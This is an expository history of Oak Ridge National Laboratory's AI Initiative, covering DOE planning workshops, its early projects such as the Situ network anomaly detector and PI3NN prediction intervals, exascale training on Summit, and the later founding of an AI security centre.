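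The review was only partly independent. Its chair, Tony Hey of Britain's Rutherford Appleton Laboratory, did not work for DOE, but he is listed as a town hall registrant. At its first session, in February 2020, the subcommittee heard first from the town halls' organisers, and Womble later briefed it on ORNL's initiative. The review's four research themes match the four areas in the town hall report almost exactly. The motto at the front of the review, that AI won't replace scientists but scientists who use it will replace those who don't, had already appeared in both Nichols's and Womble's slides.

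However, the subcommittee heard from Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, two other federal science agencies, and university researchers. It also added recommendations on training and on cooperation with other agencies and countries. Its support carries more weight than the laboratories' own, but it did not reach the same conclusion independently.

The exascale-sized programme did not follow immediately. The laboratories held more workshops in the summer of 2022, this time on AI for science, energy and security. In July 2024 DOE proposed FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology), a department-wide programme covering data, computers, AI models and their applications. A Senate bill introduced that month would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, in total more than six times the full cost of the Exascale Computing Project, but Congress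 did not pass it.

An executive order of 24 November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission and directed DOE to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform for research. The last chapter of the town hall report had set a similar goal of connecting DOE's computing and experimental facilities within ten years so that AI could direct data and computing power to wherever scientists needed them. Like the 2019 order, the 2025 order could set DOE's priorities but could not appropriate the money.

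## What the initiative first set out to do

When ORNL publicised the AI Initiative, it expected early results in three areas: 3D printing, health records, and the security of computer networks and power grids. It already had teams working on cancer reports and network security before Womble arrived. That made early results more likely, but it also makes it harder to tell what the initiative itself contributed.

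### Printing, health and security

A metal 3D printer melts powder one thin layer at a time, and flaws can form in the small pool of molten metal. *AI Initiative at ORNL*, a set of slides from June 2022 by Womble, Ramuhalli and colleagues, describes a program that searches images of the melt pool for such flaws. A neural network estimates how probable each image is, and an improbable one may show a defect. The program then works backwards through the network to find the pixels that lowered the probability, which gives the defect's position and shape. The method does not require anyone to label defects by hand first. Jiaxin Zhang's team, which included Womble, presented it at a machine-learning workshop in 2021. The slides report its use on melt-pool images but give no error rate.

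Another team wanted to plan the path of the printer's beam, which affects the grain of the finished metal. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. There are too many possible paths to try them all, so the team divided the problem into small local ones and combined the solutions. In June 2022 the team had the algorithms, but applying them to printing was still the "next phase".

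In health, ORNL already had its cancer-report project with the National Cancer Institute. Doctors write these reports as free text, while people who track cancer across a population need fixed entries, such as the organ where a tumour began. A neural network trained on reports that people have already coded can predict the entries for new ones. In March 2019 OLCF listed an award of 10 million hours of computing time to Georgia Tourassi's project on deep learning for cancer surveillance.

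*Exascale Deep Learning to Accelerate Cancer Research* (2019) reports a health result that did not involve records. It describes a run on Summit of MENNDL, the program that breeds neural network designs. The run reached 1.3 exaflops, about 38 per cent of the machine's theoretical maximum at 16-bit precision. One aim was to quickly produce networks that could then run on ordinary computers. The speed shows how well the search used Summit, not how much the networks helped cancer researchers.

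The best-documented system was Situ, a network security monitor. It looks for behaviour that is unusual for a particular machine, whereas most security software looks for the signatures of known attacks and can miss new ones. Goodall, Ragan and colleagues explain in *Situ* that the system keeps several histograms for each internal address, showing, for example, bytes per packet or the amount of data sent compared with the amount received. Separate versions cover working hours, evenings and weekends.

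For each new event, Situ adds up the probabilities of all the histogram bins that are no more likely than the one the event falls into. This sum is the p-value, and the anomaly score is −log₁₀(p). Suppose a desktop computer has a history of 100,000 events, and only 10 of them fall into the rarest bin, for very large packets. Another very large packet has a p-value of 10/100,000, or 0.0001, and a score of 4. An event with a p-value of one in a million scores 6. Situ then adds the new event to the histogram, so its model of normal behaviour keeps changing. An analyst can see which histogram produced a high score and therefore why the event looked odd.

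Goodall and colleagues tested Situ on two simulated attacks from a 2006 data set. Of the 1,000 highest-scoring events in each test, 925 belonged to the attack in one and 978 in the other. These are good results, but they don't show how many attack events scored too low to make the list. In daily use at an organisation with 5,000 users, Situ processed an average of 16,000 events a second on six computers. In one case it highlighted traffic between a router and a blacklisted address, which the commercial intrusion-prevention system had not flagged. An outsider was apparently mapping the network, although the firewall was already blocking the return traffic. Analysts complained mainly that many anomalies are harmless.

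ORNL's fact sheet *Situ* claims that the design can handle "hundreds of thousands of events per second" on ordinary hardware. It also confirms that ORNL's own security centre uses the system. CSIAC's *U2opia Signs License to Commercialize Anomaly-Detection Technology for Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that the technology company U2opia licensed the system for sale.

Situ is therefore a success for ORNL, but it is doubtful whether it counts as one for the initiative. LDRD, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA each paid for part of the work, and ORNL researchers had patented related detection methods in 2016. Situ also doesn't fulfil the promise about power grids, because it monitors computer networks.

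### One framework, used three times

The initiative also needed a research plan that would apply across such different fields. Womble's March 2020 slides on the town halls sorted uses of AI into four types:

- Classification and regression assign an input to a category or predict a number from it.
- Surrogates imitate a slow simulation.
- Inverse problems, design and optimisation work back from a result to its cause, for example from a desired strength to an alloy that would have it.
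- Control systems choose actions as conditions change, for example in running a particle accelerator.

He then listed five research areas that would support these uses. Both lists appear again in the June 2022 slides on the initiative. An earlier version of the research list, in slides by Womble (2018), had six areas.

| Area in March 2020 | What it covered | Equivalent in 2018 | Change by June 2022 |
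|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Designing experiments, checking data, running facilities | Data quality and statistics | None of substance |
| Learning | Building physics into networks, making training stable | Machine learning; merging physics and AI | More kinds of network |
| Scalability | Using thousands of processors efficiently | Computing | None |
| Assurance | Uncertainty, validation, explanation, causes | Verification, validation and explainability | Robustness added |
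| Workflow | Computing beside instruments, learning from new data as they arrive | Workflow and deployment | Minor rewording |

The 2018 slides show that Womble had most of the framework about a year before the first town hall, so it is very unlikely that the town halls gave ORNL its plan. The 2020 and 2022 slides, read alone, could suggest that they did.

There is a better case that ORNL influenced the town halls, since Womble co-led the foundations group in Washington and the report's foundations chapter stressed assurance. But by Womble's summary, the meetings organised the shared methods under foundations, data, software, hardware and computing facilities rather than under his five areas.

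The lists most likely match because Womble used his own framework for both purposes. He headed his conclusions from the town halls "My Identified Themes". The meetings may have affected the wording, since "assurance" replaced a clumsier label at some point between 2018 and March 2020. The match is good evidence that ORNL's AI director kept to a consistent plan for four years, but it does little to show that the laboratories had agreed on one.

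### The structure in 2022

By June 2022 the initiative had two thrusts, or main lines of research, and two crosscuts to support them: assurance and exploratory projects.

The thrust on scientific discovery aimed to design new materials and processes for chemistry, biology and materials science. HydraGNN, one of the example projects on the slides, fits this aim. It represents a material's atoms as a graph, a set of points joined by links, and predicts several of the material's properties at once. Accurate atomic data take considerable resources to produce, and a network trained on few examples tends to memorise them. Learning the properties together makes memorisation less likely because they are physically related.

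The thrust on robust engineering and science, called AIRES, dealt with complicated systems whose behaviour changes over time. A model of such a system has to detect the change, keep learning and adjust its decisions. The name was in use by 2020, when ORNL's *AIRES agenda 2020* (2020) included talks on gearbox failures in wind turbines, autonomous vehicles and defects in CT scans. *An overview of AI at Oak Ridge National Laboratory* (Womble, 2021) uses a similar problem as one of its two main examples, digital twins (computer models that mirror a real machine) for the accelerator at the Spallation Neutron Source.

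One of the few specific figures in the 2022 slides also came from work at the neutron source. Frank Liu's team put a model that predicts errant beams on a programmable chip beside the accelerator. The model produced an answer 60 nanoseconds after the last signal arrived, whereas ordinary processors usually take milliseconds. The slides do not show how often the predictions were right.

The initiative organised its thrusts around types of problem that many fields share. Neither health records nor network security had its own thrust, though ORNL listed medicine and cybersecurity among its uses of AI.

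### Training on the whole of Summit

The clearest early example of scalability is *Exascale Deep Learning for Scientific Inverse Problems*, which Womble included in his March 2020 slides. An electron microscope can fire a beam through a material and record the pattern of scattered electrons. Scientists want to work out the arrangement of the atoms from this pattern, but the detector records only the intensity of the electron waves. It loses their phase (how their peaks and troughs line up), which is half of the information needed.

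Calculating the pattern from known atoms is much easier. The team therefore simulated patterns for more than 60,000 crystal structures and trained a network of 220 million weights to reverse the calculation. Each of 27,600 GPUs trained a copy of the network on one example at a time. In the existing software, one processor became a bottleneck because it collected messages from all the others to determine which updates were ready to combine. The team gave each processor a short string of bits to mark its finished updates, so that a single operation could compare all the strings. It also grouped small updates into larger messages.

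The result was a scaling efficiency of 93 per cent on 4,600 of Summit's nodes, meaning that they processed 93 per cent of the examples they would have processed if adding nodes had caused no delay. The peak speed was 2.15 exaflops at 16-bit precision, counting only the time spent calculating. The sustained speed, which also counts the time spent on communication and data handling, was 1.54 exaflops.

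The scientific result was weaker. In the paper's illustrated example, neither the network trained on 128 nodes nor the one trained on 1,024 recovered the material correctly across the whole image, although the abstract calls the reconstruction "atomically-accurate". The larger run came visibly closer, but it was also trained on more data, because each added GPU brought new examples. All the test data were simulated. The team had shown that Summit could train one very large network efficiently, and had made a promising start on the microscopy.

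### Assurance, and how PI3NN works

The 2022 slides define the goal of assurance as the "optimal, robust, transparent, and safe application of AI" to the laboratory's problems. It had four parts:

- Uncertainty quantification estimates how far to trust a prediction and detects when new data differ from the training data.
- Verification and validation check that the data contain enough information to build the model and that the model behaves as expected.
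- Explanation and interpretation show which inputs matter and whether the model is consistent with physics.
- Causal analysis investigates what affects what.

PI3NN, a method for the first part, was one of the initiative's own projects. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *PI3NN*, acknowledge money from the initiative and from DOE's applied mathematics programme. The method gives a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. It uses three neural networks, and one of the paper's tests, on the delays of American flights, is a convenient illustration:

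1. The first network, f, learns to predict the delay from facts such as the distance and the time spent taxiing.
2. The program adds a constant, ν, to every prediction, so that half of the true delays in the training data lie above the predictions and half below.
3. The second network, u, learns how far above the prediction the later flights tend to be. The third, l, learns how far below it the others tend to be.
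4. The program finds two multipliers, α and β, that leave the required share of training cases outside the interval.

For a flight x, the interval runs from f(x) + ν − βl(x) to f(x) + ν + αu(x). Suppose the shifted prediction, f(x) + ν, is 10 minutes, l(x) is 4, u(x) is 12, β is 2 and α is 2.5. The interval then runs from 2 to 40 minutes. It is lopsided because long delays are more common than early arrivals in this made-up case.

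With 1,000 training cases and a 90 per cent interval, step 4 leaves 50 cases above the upper limit and 50 below the lower one. If 1,000 new cases come from the same source, about 900 should fall inside their intervals. The method can't identify the other 100 in advance. A user who wants 99 per cent intervals only has to repeat step 4, since the three networks stay the same.

Liu and colleagues tested 95 per cent intervals on nine public data sets. On average across different settings, the intervals contained 94 or 95 per cent of the new cases in each set. The worst single result was 87 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for one rival method.

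These figures depend on new cases resembling the old ones. To flag unfamiliar inputs, PI3NN starts the second and third networks with outputs about ten times too large. Training reduces these outputs only where there are data, so the interval stays wide elsewhere. The confidence score is the average width of the training intervals divided by the width of the new one, capped at 1.

In one test, the networks learned from 5,000 cases and were then given 1,000 from a shifted range. They scored an average of 0.91 on the training cases and 0.28 on the unfamiliar ones. Without the large starting values, they scored 0.80 on the unfamiliar cases, which would have looked reassuring. In the flight test, networks trained on flights from the smallest airports scored 0.92 on other flights from such airports and 0.24 on flights from the largest hubs.

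The method gives a separate interval for each output, which makes it awkward for models that produce whole images, and it does not guarantee that intervals will widen everywhere outside the training data. It also cannot detect when a network relies on a quirk of one microscope, because new images from that microscope will resemble its training data. Finding that error requires validation or causal analysis.

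Assurance overlaps with security but has a different purpose. PI3NN is designed to detect inputs that happen to be unusual, whereas an attacker may design an input to look normal. Assurance also differs from alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. A beam-path planner could predict its results accurately and still make bad parts if its designers had rewarded the wrong quality. The 2022 slides mention ethics, but the four parts of assurance do not include choosing the right goal.

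### A new director and a security centre

Prasanna Balaprakash became director in March 2023, when Womble retired. In the laboratory's announcement, he promised "foundational, scalable and applied technologies" for fields such as materials, health and nuclear engineering. Most of these goals were similar to Womble's. The newer element was Balaprakash's expectation that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-like abilities, would help advance science.

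Prasanna Balaprakash's ORNL staff profile describes the initiative as a multimillion-dollar LDRD portfolio with more than 10 projects and over 50 researchers. These figures cover the initiative itself, unlike the laboratory's earlier counts of AI users. The profile gives the initiative's aim as "secure, trustworthy, and energy-efficient" AI.

The wording has varied since. Georgia Tech's *ORNL Core Universities AI Workshop 2023* (2023) has "safe" instead of "secure", and ORNL's *Dr. Prasanna Balaprakash*, a 2025 speaker profile, has "scalable". In September 2025 the initiative's own page still used "secure, trustworthy, and energy efficient". "Trustworthy" continues the early work on assurance. Energy efficiency became a headline aim more recently, although Womble's plan always included efficient computing.

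ORNL has also attributed the initiative's newer aim to its founding. ORNL's *Tourassi named associate laboratory director* describes the initiative as "founded in 2019" to advance safe, trustworthy and energy-efficient AI. The May 2018 fact sheet shows that this date is too late. The stated purpose is also doubtful, since ORNL's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development Program FY 2023 Completed Projects Report* (2024) gives the founding goal as fundamental AI research for science and engineering, which fits the early documents much better. Publicity is a poor guide to continuity, as the initiative's page attributes to Balaprakash, almost word for word, a sentence about ORNL's unique expertise that an early fact sheet had attributed to Womble.

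The projects are better evidence. Seven AI Initiative projects ended in fiscal 2023. Their subjects included uncertainty in neutron data, surrogate models and reinforcement learning, all of which fit Womble's plan. None of the titles mentions 3D printing, health records or network security. Later projects moved towards foundation models, large networks that scientists can adapt to many tasks. ORNL's *AI Initiative projects receive NAIRR, INCITE awards for foundation models* describes models for the Earth system, turbulence and 3D imaging. Although the technique is new to the initiative, using the largest available computer has long been a priority.

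Later in 2023 ORNL launched the Center for AI Security Research (CAISER), with partners including the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security. CAISER studies how people can attack or misuse AI. An attacker might "poison" a model by adding false examples to its training data, or put tape on a stop sign so a car's vision system fails to recognise it. The centre's first subjects were cybersecurity, biometrics, geospatial intelligence and nuclear nonproliferation.

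ORNL presented CAISER as an expansion of the AI Initiative, and both are concerned with whether people can rely on AI. But Situ and the other early security work used AI to protect networks, while CAISER focuses on protecting AI itself. In fiscal 2023, ORNL's research on defending AI against attacks belonged to a separate LDRD initiative on cybersecurity, so CAISER probably owes at least as much to that programme as to the AI Initiative.
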